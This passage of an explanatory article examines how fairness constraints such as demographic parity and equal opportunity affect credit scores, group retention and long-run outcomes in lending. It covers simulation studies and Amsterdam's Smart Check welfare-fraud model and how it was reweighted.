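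A partial constraint may work better than exact equality. Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that pays a penalty for the gap between the groups instead of being required to close it. As the penalty grows, the bank's policy moves from the unconstrained one to the fully constrained one. When A makes up 95% of applicants, a moderate penalty on the gap in selection rates would raise B's rate to 40%, the peak of its curve, and leave A's at 80%. A larger penalty would push B's rate past the peak.

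### Equal opportunity can select too many or too few

Equal opportunity can cause the same kind of harm. The unconstrained bank approves 86% of A's repayers but only 35% of B's. When A makes up 95% of applicants, the bank under equal opportunity keeps its policy for A and approves 86% of B's repayers too. To reach that rate, it has to approve 69% of B, and B's average score falls by 3 points.

This is less harmful than demographic parity, which would require 80%. B's repayers are concentrated among its high scorers, so the bank can find most of them without approving as many people. Liu and colleagues identify conditions under which equal opportunity raises B's average score whenever demographic parity does. The conditions are that the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that B's are all lower by a fixed amount, that the chance of repaying rises in a straight line with the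 score, and that approving everyone above B's average score would help B. For some group sizes, equal opportunity then raises B's average score even when demographic parity lowers it.

But equal opportunity can also reduce the number of loans to B, which demographic parity never does if the bank would approve a smaller share of B than of A without any constraint. This can happen when B's applicants vary widely in their chance of repaying. Suppose half of B's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 10% chance. In A, 60% of applicants have a 90% chance and the rest have a 70% chance. The bank approves only the people with a 90% chance, which is 50% of B and 60% of A. B has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate, 90% against 66%, because almost all of B's repayers are in the half that the bank approves.

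Equal opportunity therefore treats B as the favoured group. If the two groups are the same size, the cheapest way for the bank to comply is to refuse some of B's best applicants. B's selection rate falls from 50% to 37% and its average gain falls from 26.3 points to 19.2, while nobody in A is better off. Under demographic parity, the bank would instead cut A's selection rate to 50% and leave B's unchanged.

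Neither criterion is therefore always better for the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues found cases in which demographic parity causes harm and equal opportunity brings improvement, and cases in which the opposite happens. To find out which applies, a bank needs the full distribution of scores in both groups, not just the base rates.

### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black people with non-Hispanic white people and used national population figures to set the groups' shares at 18% and 82%. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. To match the data, they let people with the same score have different repayment rates in the two groups, which the theory did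 not.

The experiment used two kinds of bank. The first loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. With this bank, demographic parity approved so many Black applicants that their average score fell, which is active harm. Equal opportunity caused no active harm and changed the average about as much as the unconstrained policy did. Neither criterion caused active harm with the second bank, which loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

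A stricter bank can make demographic parity safer because it also wants to lend less to the advantaged group. In the five-band example, a bank with a ratio of 10 lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 91%. Without a fairness constraint, it approves 40% of A and nobody in B. Demographic parity therefore cannot raise B's approval rate above 40%, which is B's best rate. If A makes up 95% of applicants, the common rate is 40%, and B gains 12 points on average instead of nothing. The same constraint on the same people lowered B's average by 12 points when the bank was more generous.

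The simulation may understate the risk from demographic parity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) report in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that Black people make up only 12% of the two groups combined in the actual credit data. Under the rule for the common selection rate, a smaller share for the disadvantaged group can only raise that rate or leave it unchanged.

The bank in the simulation knows each person's chance of repaying and sets exact thresholds. Most organisations instead train a model and apply a standard tool to make it fairer. Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, tested this on 100,000 simulated people drawn from the same credit data, using the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150. They combined four types of model with two fairness algorithms and five criteria. Most of the 40 combinations did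 not improve the average score change for Black applicants, and any improvement was minimal. White applicants' average change improved in 22.

### When the bank underestimates a group

So far we have assumed that the bank estimates applicants' scores correctly. If it systematically underestimates B's scores, it will select too few people from B, and a fairness constraint becomes more likely to help. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimation lowers B's selection rate both without a constraint and under demographic parity. They prove the same for equal opportunity if the bank also underestimates the true positive rate that each policy would achieve in B.

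Suppose group A makes up 82% of applicants, and the bank believes that everyone in group B is 20 percentage points less likely to repay than they really are. The best applicants in B then appear to have only a 70% chance of repaying, so without a fairness constraint the bank refuses the whole group.

| Bank's view of B | No constraint: selection rate and average change | Demographic parity: selection rate and average change |
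|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20%, +10.5 | 60%, +4.5 |
| 20 points too low | 0%, 0 | 40%, +12 |

Compared with no constraint, B loses 6 points under demographic parity when the scores are accurate, but gains 12 points when the bank underestimates B's scores. The two errors partly cancel out because the constraint pushes the bank to lend more to B, while the underestimated scores lead it to lend less.

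An organisation that suspects such an error therefore has a better case for a constraint, but it can't rely on the errors cancelling out. If A made up 95% of applicants, the bank would still approve 80% of B despite underestimating B's scores, and B's average score would fall by 12 points. By the same reasoning, a bank that overestimates a group's scores is more likely to lend too much to it.

### What the model assumes about people's lives

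The simulation uses real credit scores, but Liu and colleagues chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points rather than measuring them. The boundary between help and harm depends on these figures. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, approving 80% of B would raise its average score by 12 points rather than lower it by 12. The default data also cover all of a person's accounts, so they do not show how the same person would have managed one additional loan.

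The model also treats refusal as harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score slightly, but they consider this effect small compared with that of a default. Refusal can also cost people a car they need for work or the chance to start a business, and a credit score may not reflect such losses. They note that a cost of refusal is easy to add. Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, assume in their simulation that a refused applicant loses 50 points. With that assumption, B's average change in the five-band example becomes:

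| Selection rate in B | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | −29.5 |
| 40% | +12 | −18 |
| 60% | +4.5 | −15.5 |
| 80% | −12 | −22 |

The best selection rate rises from 40% to 60%. The unconstrained bank now causes active harm, and even a constraint that raises B's selection rate to 80% is better for the group than no constraint. Nobody has established that 50 points is the right figure, but the example shows that the case against demographic parity depends heavily on what happens to the people a bank refuses.

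Liu and colleagues argue that their model captures the harm of refusal in another way, as a growing gap between the groups' average scores. When the unconstrained bank approves 80% of A and 20% of B, A's average score rises by 45.6 points and B's by 10.5, so the gap widens by about 35 points. Demographic parity does not necessarily slow this growth. If the bank approves 80% of both groups, A still gains 45.6 points while B loses 12, and the gap widens by almost 58 points.

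A group's average outcome can also improve while more of its members default. If the bank approves 20 of 100 applicants from B, it can expect 18 to repay and two to default. If it approves 40, it can expect 32 to repay and eight to default. The second policy is better on average by 1.5 points, but it has four times as many defaults. Someone who thinks that pushing a person into default is much worse than denying another person a loan would prefer the first policy, even though it is further from the peak of the outcome curve. Liu and colleagues list variance and individual outcomes as future work.

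### Aiming at the outcome directly

If a bank knows how its decisions affect people's scores, Liu and colleagues propose that it maximise the disadvantaged group's average change in score, rather than use equal approval rates as a substitute for helping the group. The bank would also limit how much profit it gives up. The best policy is then to approve the group's highest scorers until the bank reaches either the peak of the outcome curve or its limit on lost profit.

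Suppose the bank has 820 applicants in A and 180 in B, and makes $1 on each repaid loan. Without a constraint, it earns about $412.

| Policy | Selection rate, A and B | Average change in B | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80%, 20% | +10.5 | $0 |
| Demographic parity | 60%, 60% | +4.5 | $113 |
| Maximise B's outcome, budget of $9 | 80%, 30% | +11.25 | $9 |
| Maximise B's outcome, budget of $18 or more | 80%, 40% | +12 | $18 |

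Demographic parity costs the bank over six times as much as the last policy and is worse for both groups. A budget above $18 makes no difference, because lending more to B would lower B's average score.

The last policy leaves a 40-point gap in selection rates, which some people will find unacceptable whatever its effects on credit scores. But it treats applicants consistently in that everyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds gets a loan, whether they belong to A or B. As long as the score predicts repayment equally well in both groups, the bank can apply this rule without knowing anyone's group.

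Rolf and colleagues extended the idea to predictions about individuals. Their policymaker gives each person a profit score, which is the expected gain to the organisation, and a welfare score, which is the expected benefit to the person or to society. It then selects everyone for whom:

(1 − α) × profit score + α × welfare score ≥ 0

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the policymaker cares about welfare. In the five-band example, a loan to someone in the second band costs the bank $0.50 and raises the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average. The bank should make the loan if it values each point at about 7 cents or more. It should never lend to the third band, because those loans lose money and lower the borrowers' scores.

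Profit maximisation under demographic parity fits the same framework. It amounts to giving every loan to group B the same welfare score, whether the borrower has a 70% or a 20% chance of repaying. The criterion can therefore lead a bank to keep lending to B past the point where loans help.

Rolf and colleagues tested their method on about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, using viewers' engagement in place of profit and a measure of video quality in place of welfare. They found that average quality could rise substantially with almost no loss of engagement. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) later simulated repeated lending in *Simulating Eutopia*, and also got better long-term results by targeting the groups' wealth than by equalising true positive rates.

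All of these methods depend on predicting outcomes well. Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss from using imperfect predictions is no more than the average error in the profit scores times (1 − α), plus the average error in the welfare scores times α. Accurate welfare scores therefore matter more as a policymaker puts more weight on welfare. A bank can check its profit predictions against its own accounts, but it rarely tracks what happens to its customers, let alone to the people it refuses. If a default actually lowered borrowers' scores by 300 points rather than 150, approving 40% of B would leave the group's average score unchanged, while the unconstrained bank would raise it by 7.5 points.

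## What happens when decisions are repeated for years?

A bank that lends every year will see applicants affected by its earlier decisions. A past loan may have helped someone start a business or ended in default. People who expect a refusal may not bother to improve their finances, and people the bank has refused may never apply again. The bank then retrains its classifier on data from those who remain. Liu and colleagues modelled only one round of lending. Over many rounds, a fairness constraint can permanently close the gap between two groups, widen it, or create a gap where none would have arisen. The result depends mostly on how people respond to the bank's decisions.

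### When decisions change who can repay

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, modelled a bank that chooses the most profitable policy each year without looking ahead. After each decision, some people become able to repay a loan and others stop being able to. If p is a group's base rate this year, next year's is:

p × (share of this year's repayers who remain able to repay) + (1 − p) × (share of the others who become able to repay)

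Both shares depend on whom the bank accepts. Acceptance may give people resources that help them repay in future, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also make them complacent, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. The next table gives an invented example of each. The strict threshold has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the lenient one has rates of 80% and 20%.

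| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-repayer can repay next year, if refused | 10% | 30% |
| The same, if accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that a repayer can still repay next year, if refused | 80% | 90% |
| The same, if accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Long-run base rate, strict threshold | 46% | 64% |
| Long-run base rate, lenient threshold | 54% | 59% |

A constraint that makes the bank more lenient towards a group therefore raises the group's base rate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

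Zhang and colleagues then asked how constraints affect two groups in equilibrium, when base rates have stopped changing. They first considered groups that would reach the same base rate with no constraint. Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the base rates stay equal if repayers have the same distribution of scores in both groups and so do non-repayers. If these distributions differ between the groups, either constraint makes the base rates unequal. In the following example, the bank has a more informative score for group A than for group B, but B's members gain more from a loan.

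| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-repayer can repay next year, if refused | 10% | 10% |
| The same, if accepted | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that a repayer can still repay next year, if refused | 70% | 80% |
| The same, if accepted | 90% | 90% |
| True and false positive rates, no constraint | 80%, 20% | 60%, 10% |
| Long-run base rate | 50% | 50% |
| True and false positive rates, equal opportunity | 70%, 15% | 70%, 20% |
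| Long-run base rate | 45% | 58% |

The example holds the bank's true and false positive rates fixed, whereas in the full model the bank adjusts its thresholds as the base rates change. In both, the constraint does damage because it changes the different treatment under which the two groups had reached equality.

Such natural equality requires a coincidence, so Zhang and colleagues also studied groups that would end up unequal. Suppose that equally qualified students get the same test scores whatever their background, but richer students can afford more help after a rejection. Both constraints then narrow the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates and widen it if lack of motivation dominates. Suppose instead that the groups respond identically to decisions, but unqualified students in B get lower scores than unqualified students in A. If the leg-up effect dominates and the gain from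 a good decision is large enough relative to the loss from a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may go too far and make A the disadvantaged group.

In a test of the model on FICO credit scores, with simulated responses in which the leg-up effect dominated, demographic parity generally brought Black and white borrowers closer to equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. Equal opportunity could widen the gap when people who would have repaid a loan were likely to lose their ability to repay after being refused one.

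A population may also never reach a stable state. Zhang and colleagues tried 125 sets of assumptions on the COMPAS data, where a positive decision means jail. In every set, jail made later reoffending less likely, and in 29% of them the reoffending rate oscillated. When many people reoffend, courts jail more people and reoffending falls. Courts then become more lenient, and reoffending rises again.

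Changing the threshold can move a group's long-run base rate only within a limited range. In the leg-up column of the first table, that range runs from 33% if the bank refuses everyone to 75% if it accepts everyone. If another group's range lies wholly below 33%, perhaps because its members have less family money to fall back on, no pair of thresholds can make the groups' long-run base rates equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four chances in the table always raises the long-run base rate. Training for borrowers, or advice for people the bank refuses, can therefore lift a group's base rate above the highest level that any threshold could reach.

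### When people decide whether to train

The incentive to train depends on how much training improves a person's chances. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to acquire a skill and employers who then see an imperfect test result and decide whom to promote. The two groups of workers have the same training costs. If promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker, training is worth $10,000 times the difference between a trained worker's chance of promotion and an untrained worker's. That difference is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

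If employers believe that few members of group B are trained, they set a stricter standard for B. Members of B then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, which confirms the employers' belief. Coate and Loury asked whether requiring equal promotion rates would break this cycle. Suppose that 32% of workers in each group can train for $5,000 or less, 45% for $5,500 or less and 60% for $6,000 or less. Suppose also that B is so small that the rule barely affects the standard for A.

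| | Chance of promotion, trained and untrained | Value of training | Share who train | Share promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 20% | $6,000 | 60% | 56% |
| B, before the rule | 60%, 5% | $5,500 | 45% | 30% |
| B, under the rule, bad outcome | 90%, 40% | $5,000 | 32% | 56% |
| B, under the rule, good outcome | 80%, 20% | $6,000 | 60% | 56% |

In the bad outcome, employers still expect less of B and meet the rule by lowering B's standard. Untrained workers in B then have a good chance of promotion, so they have less reason to train, and only 51% of the people promoted from B are trained, compared with 86% in A. In the good outcome, employers treat both groups alike and the rule is no longer needed. Both outcomes satisfy the rule, which is why Coate and Loury call their results mixed. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would remove stereotypes more reliably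 than forcing employers to promote them.

A lower standard doesn't always weaken the incentive to train. If the standard for B is so strict that even trained workers rarely pass, lowering it makes training more worthwhile. Lowering it does harm when untrained workers start to pass too.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, both groups have the same natural ability, but training costs more for members of a group in which fewer people have succeeded. Firms must hire equal shares of both groups into entry-level jobs. They are then free to choose whom to hire for permanent jobs, and they base that choice on each worker's performance record.

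The rule lets equally able people from both groups enter, so more members of B succeed than before. This lowers the cost of training for the next generation, who then succeed more often too. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge on a single equilibrium in which they do equally well. The rule then has no further effect, because firms would hire equal shares anyway. If demand for skilled workers is high enough to keep wages at their maximum, B ends up better off than if firms had ignored group membership, and the other group ends up no worse off.

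The two models differ mainly in whether people can be hired without training. Coate and Loury's employers see only a noisy test, so lowering the standard lets untrained workers through. Hu and Chen's firms observe how much each worker has invested in training, so nobody gets an entry-level job without reaching the required level, and workers have to perform well to be hired again. An employer who wants a parity rule to have lasting benefits should therefore apply it at entry and judge everyone by performance afterwards.

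The leg-up example shows how a temporary rule can have a permanent effect. Suppose the bank has no useful score, so it must accept everyone in the group or nobody, and it accepts them only if at least half would repay. If it refuses everyone, the base rate settles at 33% and refusing remains the best policy. If a rule makes it accept everyone, the base rate rises to 50% after one year and 60% after two. The bank then has no reason to stop, even if the rule ends, and the base rate climbs towards 75%. The bank's error rate rises from 33% to 67% in the first year, but eventually falls to 25%.

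Retraining would never have found this better policy. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) call a model stable if it is the best model for the population that its own use has produced, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the population it would produce. Refusing everyone and accepting everyone are both stable here, but only accepting everyone could be optimal. A bank that had always refused this group would have no data from which to learn this.

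People may also learn from others who succeed. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, simulated students who imitate someone with a better predicted grade if the benefit exceeds the effort. They measured effort by how far a student would have to climb in their own group's ranking, since an achievement that is common in one group may be rare in another. Under a fairness constraint, women with better predictions became role models for other women but had less reason to improve themselves. By one measure, a weak constraint made women's and men's qualifications less separated, while a strong one made them more separated than at the start. Another measure barely changed.

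### When people leave

A group that gets poor service may stop using it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) showed how this can turn an initially fair model into an unfair one. Suppose a speech-recognition service gains 100 new users from each of two groups every month, and each month the share of a group that leaves equals its error rate. With error rates of 10% for A and 20% for B, the service ends up with 1,000 users from A and 500 from B. If the company then retrains the model to minimise average error, A counts twice as much as B. If the new error rates are 8% and 30%, the numbers of users move towards 1,250 and 333, and B's share falls from a third to about a fifth.

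Minimising the worst group's error counteracts this cycle because it gives the most weight to the group most likely to leave. Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to do this without knowing anyone's group. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe one version of the method, which ignores users whose loss is below a cut-off and squares the amount by which everyone else's loss exceeds it. With a cut-off of 0.3, a user with a loss of 0.9 counts nine times as much as a user with a loss of 0.5. The method protects groups that nobody has labelled, but it also gives extra weight to people whose records are wrong.

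The criterion that keeps both groups in the system depends on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) suggests that users of speaker verification or medical diagnosis may leave because of errors, while loan and job applicants may leave because of refusals. The lender from the first section has an error rate of 20% in both groups, so if people left because of errors, both groups would lose people at the same rate. But it refuses 44% of A and 62% of B. If 100 new applicants join each group every year and everyone it refuses leaves for good, B's share of applicants falls from half to about 42%. Demographic parity would prevent this because it requires equal refusal rates.

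Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues consider a third reason in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. Their simulated applicants drop out after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. If a refusal is unjust when the applicant would have repaid, the lender unjustly refuses 12% of A and 6% of B. Unjust refusals would then drive away A's members faster than B's, and a constraint that favoured B would address the wrong problem.

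People who leave also stop supplying data, and when a classifier determines where new data is collected, its mistakes may never be detected. Gohar and colleagues describe research on predictive policing, where sending more officers to an area produces more recorded crime there, which is then used to justify sending more officers. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records list 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day the police choose a district at random in proportion to these records, and they record one incident wherever they go. The first district's expected share of the records stays at 60% however long this continues. One remedy is to give less weight to incidents from places the police visit often. Lenders have the same problem because they don't see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

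### Criteria that hold in training and fail in use

Even if the same people apply every year, a classifier can stop meeting its fairness criterion because its predictions change what happens to them. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Among low-income applicants, 30% would buy a home without a loan and 81% would with one. Lenders originally approve 30% of these applicants in each group, so about 45% become homeowners. The classifier predicts that none of them will, which is correct for about 55% of them in each group.

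Suppose loan officers then use the predictions to help the poorer group by approving 90% of its low-income applicants. About 76% of them now become homeowners, so the classifier's negative predictions are right only 24% of the time in that group, but still 55% of the time in the other. The policy has helped the poorer group, but an auditor would conclude that the classifier has become unfair and less accurate.

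Mishler and Dalmasso prove that changes in decisions can break equalized odds and equal predictive values in this way. Demographic parity is unaffected because it doesn't depend on outcomes. That result assumes that the applicants do not change, so it doesn't cover the longer-term shifts described above.

One proposal is to compare predictions with what would have happened under a fixed decision, such as refusing everyone. In one lending example, 30% of low-income applicants in both groups would have bought a home without a loan, and changing the lending policy doesn't alter that figure. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a borrower without the loan. The auditor has to estimate it, which usually requires data on everything that influenced both the lender's decision and the outcome.

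In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, a lender that met equal opportunity at every step did not meet it over the whole period. The simulations, described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), extended the lending model of Liu and colleagues to many steps. For example, suppose a lender accepts 50% of repayers in both groups in the first year and 80% in the second. Group A has 100 repayers each year, while group B has 80 in the first year and 20 in the second. Over both years, the lender accepts 65% of A's repayers (130 of 200) but only 56% of B's (56 of 100).

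Both figures are correct. Each year's rates show whether the lender treated that year's applicants alike, and the total shows that more of B's repayers applied when credit was scarce. Gohar and colleagues describe a proposal by Xu and colleagues to use the total for long-term fairness. An organisation that reports only yearly rates could miss such a difference.

### When the fairer policy is better for lender and borrowers

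Valdrighi and colleagues found conditions under which ignoring fairness is a mistake, whereas the models so far give several reasons to fear that a constraint will backfire. They consider a lender that uses past data to identify its best policies, ranging from one chosen only for profit or accuracy to one chosen only for fairness. On past data, each fairer policy yields less profit or accuracy. But borrowers' scores change once the lender starts using a policy, and each policy produces a different population. A fairer policy may then do at least as well on profit or accuracy as a less fair one and still be fairer.

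A loan can turn a marginal applicant into a good customer. Suppose a bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, and that repaying raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan by five percentage points. The bank expects no profit from a first loan to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If they repay, their chance rises to 85% and a second loan earns $0.25 on average. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Accepting the applicant therefore earns the bank an average of $0.20 in the next round, compared with nothing if it refuses them.

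An applicant with a 79% chance of repaying costs the bank $0.05 on the first loan but brings in about $0.16 on the second. The bank's past data would show only the $0.05 loss. At 75%, the first loan costs $0.25, and even a borrower who repays it rises only to the break-even point, so the bank never recovers the $0.25. Valdrighi and colleagues measure the lender's loss only after scores have changed, so their comparison leaves out the cost of the first loans.

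The conditions depend on how fairness is defined. If it means protecting the worst-off group by reducing the highest group refusal rate, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate. In that case, the lender should give fairness at least some minimum weight if accepting disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. For a lender that counts only profits and losses on its loans, this is true whenever repayment improves a borrower's prospects. If fairness instead counts only refusals of people who would repay, the theorem also requires that a refusal lower a person's score no more than a default does.

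If the aim is to equalise the groups, the lender may comply by refusing more people from the advantaged group, who would also have become better customers. In that case, the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss from the advantaged one, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other after deployment, since that would open a gap in the opposite direction.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on FICO data by simulating 500,000 applicants. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. They varied the gain from repaying and gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1. The next table shows the results when the aim was to protect the worst-off group. The policy that ignored fairness required Black applicants to score about 655.

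| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer policy beats | Score required of Black applicants at the lowest unbeaten weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

The score required of white applicants stayed at about 600 throughout, so none of these improvements came from leveling down. The result reversed when the aim was to equalise refusal rates and repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score. At a fairness weight of 0.4, the lender raised the threshold for white applicants to about 700. Most applicants were white, so the business lost by refusing more of them outweighed the gains from lending to Black borrowers, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

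A lender's predictions can become more accurate while borrowers become worse off. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan left a borrower's credit score unchanged and defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. As the lender gave fairness more weight, it accepted more Black applicants and their average chance of repaying later fell, yet the lender's accuracy improved. To see why, suppose a group of applicants each have a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender is wrong about half of them. If it accepts them all, half default, and their chance of repaying the next loan might fall to 20%. The lender can then refuse the defaulters and be right about 80% of them. Its average error across the whole group falls from 50% to 35%, and so does the group's average chance of repaying.

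A lender that measured its profits and losses on actual loans saw no such improvement in the same test, so profit is a safer measure here than accuracy. Fairness measures can also mislead. If being refused makes people less able to repay, fewer of them will later count as wrongly refused, and equal opportunity may appear to improve because people have become worse off.

### Why the models disagree

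Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how acceptance affects people. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that repaying a loan never lowers a borrower's score, and they leave out any effect on effort. Coate and Loury focus on the effort people make before the decision, which an easier standard can reduce. Zhang and colleagues consider both the case where acceptance helps people and the case where it demotivates them, and get opposite results. Someone who believes that a first loan or job mostly gives people resources and experience should therefore expect more benefit from a fairness constraint than someone who believes that people relax once accepted.

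The models also make different assumptions about whether differences between groups are permanent. Hu and Chen assume that the groups have equal ability and that one group's disadvantage fades as it succeeds, so a temporary rule can remove it. Zhang and colleagues allow one group to have permanently worse chances of becoming qualified, for instance because it has less money. A rule that changes only decisions leaves this cause in place, so the gap may return when the rule ends.

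The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on how far it lowers the lender's threshold. Valdrighi and colleagues' argument is strongest for people just below the break-even point, where the first loan costs the lender little. Exact demographic parity can push a bank far below that point, as in the one-round model. One can therefore consistently hold that a lender should relax its threshold somewhat for a disadvantaged group and that exact parity would harm that group. Valdrighi and colleagues' result covers only a single change in scores, and they leave repeated rounds to future work, so it can't show that the improvement would continue for years. Nor do the equilibrium models show how long people would have to wait for it.

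Whether a policy succeeds can depend on the measure used. Zhang and colleagues compare the groups' base rates, while Valdrighi and colleagues compare refusal rates and the lender's losses. A policy that lowered both groups' base rates to the same level would make the groups equal by the first measure, but it would be undesirable.

### Can field data decide between them?

None of these studies tests its main assumption by following real people. Zhang and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues started from real credit scores but invented the rules for how scores change. Heidari and colleagues did the same with student records. The FICO data do not show how the same people would have fared under a different decision, or whether they would have applied again.

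Some field research addresses parts of the question. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of group lending that found training and leadership among borrowers can improve repayment. This supports the idea that lenders can create a leg-up effect, but the benefit came from supporting borrowers, not from a fairness constraint. Coate and Loury cite studies of how much affirmative action raised Black Americans' earnings relative to white Americans' after the 1960s. Higher earnings are consistent with both the good and the bad outcome they describe, because employers promote equal shares of each group in both. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether more people trained and whether the gains lasted after the policy ended.

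A lender could collect better evidence on the leg-up effect from its own decisions. Applicants just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a later difference in their finances is probably due to the loan. If those just above the threshold do better, lowering it somewhat may help. The lender has to make this comparison separately for each group. The comparison would miss any change in people's effort before they apply. To measure that, researchers could compare places that adopt a rule early with places that adopt it later, and count how many people in each train or apply.

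## What happened when working systems were given a fairness target?

Most of the evidence so far comes from theory, simulations and stored data. Amsterdam's welfare department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each set a fairness target for a system used on real people, and outsiders later examined the results. Amsterdam's system met its target in testing but missed it in live use. Meta's system met its target in live use, but in an outside test the correction Meta used raised the cost of reaching people, so the same budget showed an advertisement to fewer of them.

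### Why Amsterdam chose equal false positive share

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

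In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and be right about more of them. Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

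The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age, but its designers knew that other characteristics might correlate with these.

Journalists asked the city for the model and its documentation, and the city also ran tests for them on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these rates for the original model:

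| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, the false discovery rate. Predictive parity means equalising that rate, and to achieve it the city would have had to make the model flag Dutch applicants more cautiously or non-Dutch applicants more readily.

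The city chose to equalise the false positive share because investigating people without cause harms them, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It argued that using the false discovery rate would put too narrow a focus on the efficiency of the predictions.

Equal false positive shares would still leave innocent applicants in the two groups with different risks of being flagged. The rates in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data did not merit investigation, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the model would have flagged 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch applicants.

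### Correcting the model

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

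The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. Unlike the model's errors, the caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city reweighted the model's training data to correct it. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among applicants who had not merited investigation.

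For example, suppose the training data contain 100 applicants from each group, and 50 of the Western and 70 of the non-Western applicants merited investigation. If each of the 50 counts as 1.2 people and each of the 70 as about 0.86, both groups have a weighted total of 60 people who merited investigation. If the remaining applicants are weighted to count as 40 people in each group, the data no longer show a link between nationality and meriting investigation. The model is therefore less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk.

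In testing, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and it did not try to correct the bias against men.

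Lighthouse Reports says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. That claim is too strong where better data are available. But reweighting adds no new information about anyone, so it mostly moves mistakes from one group to another.

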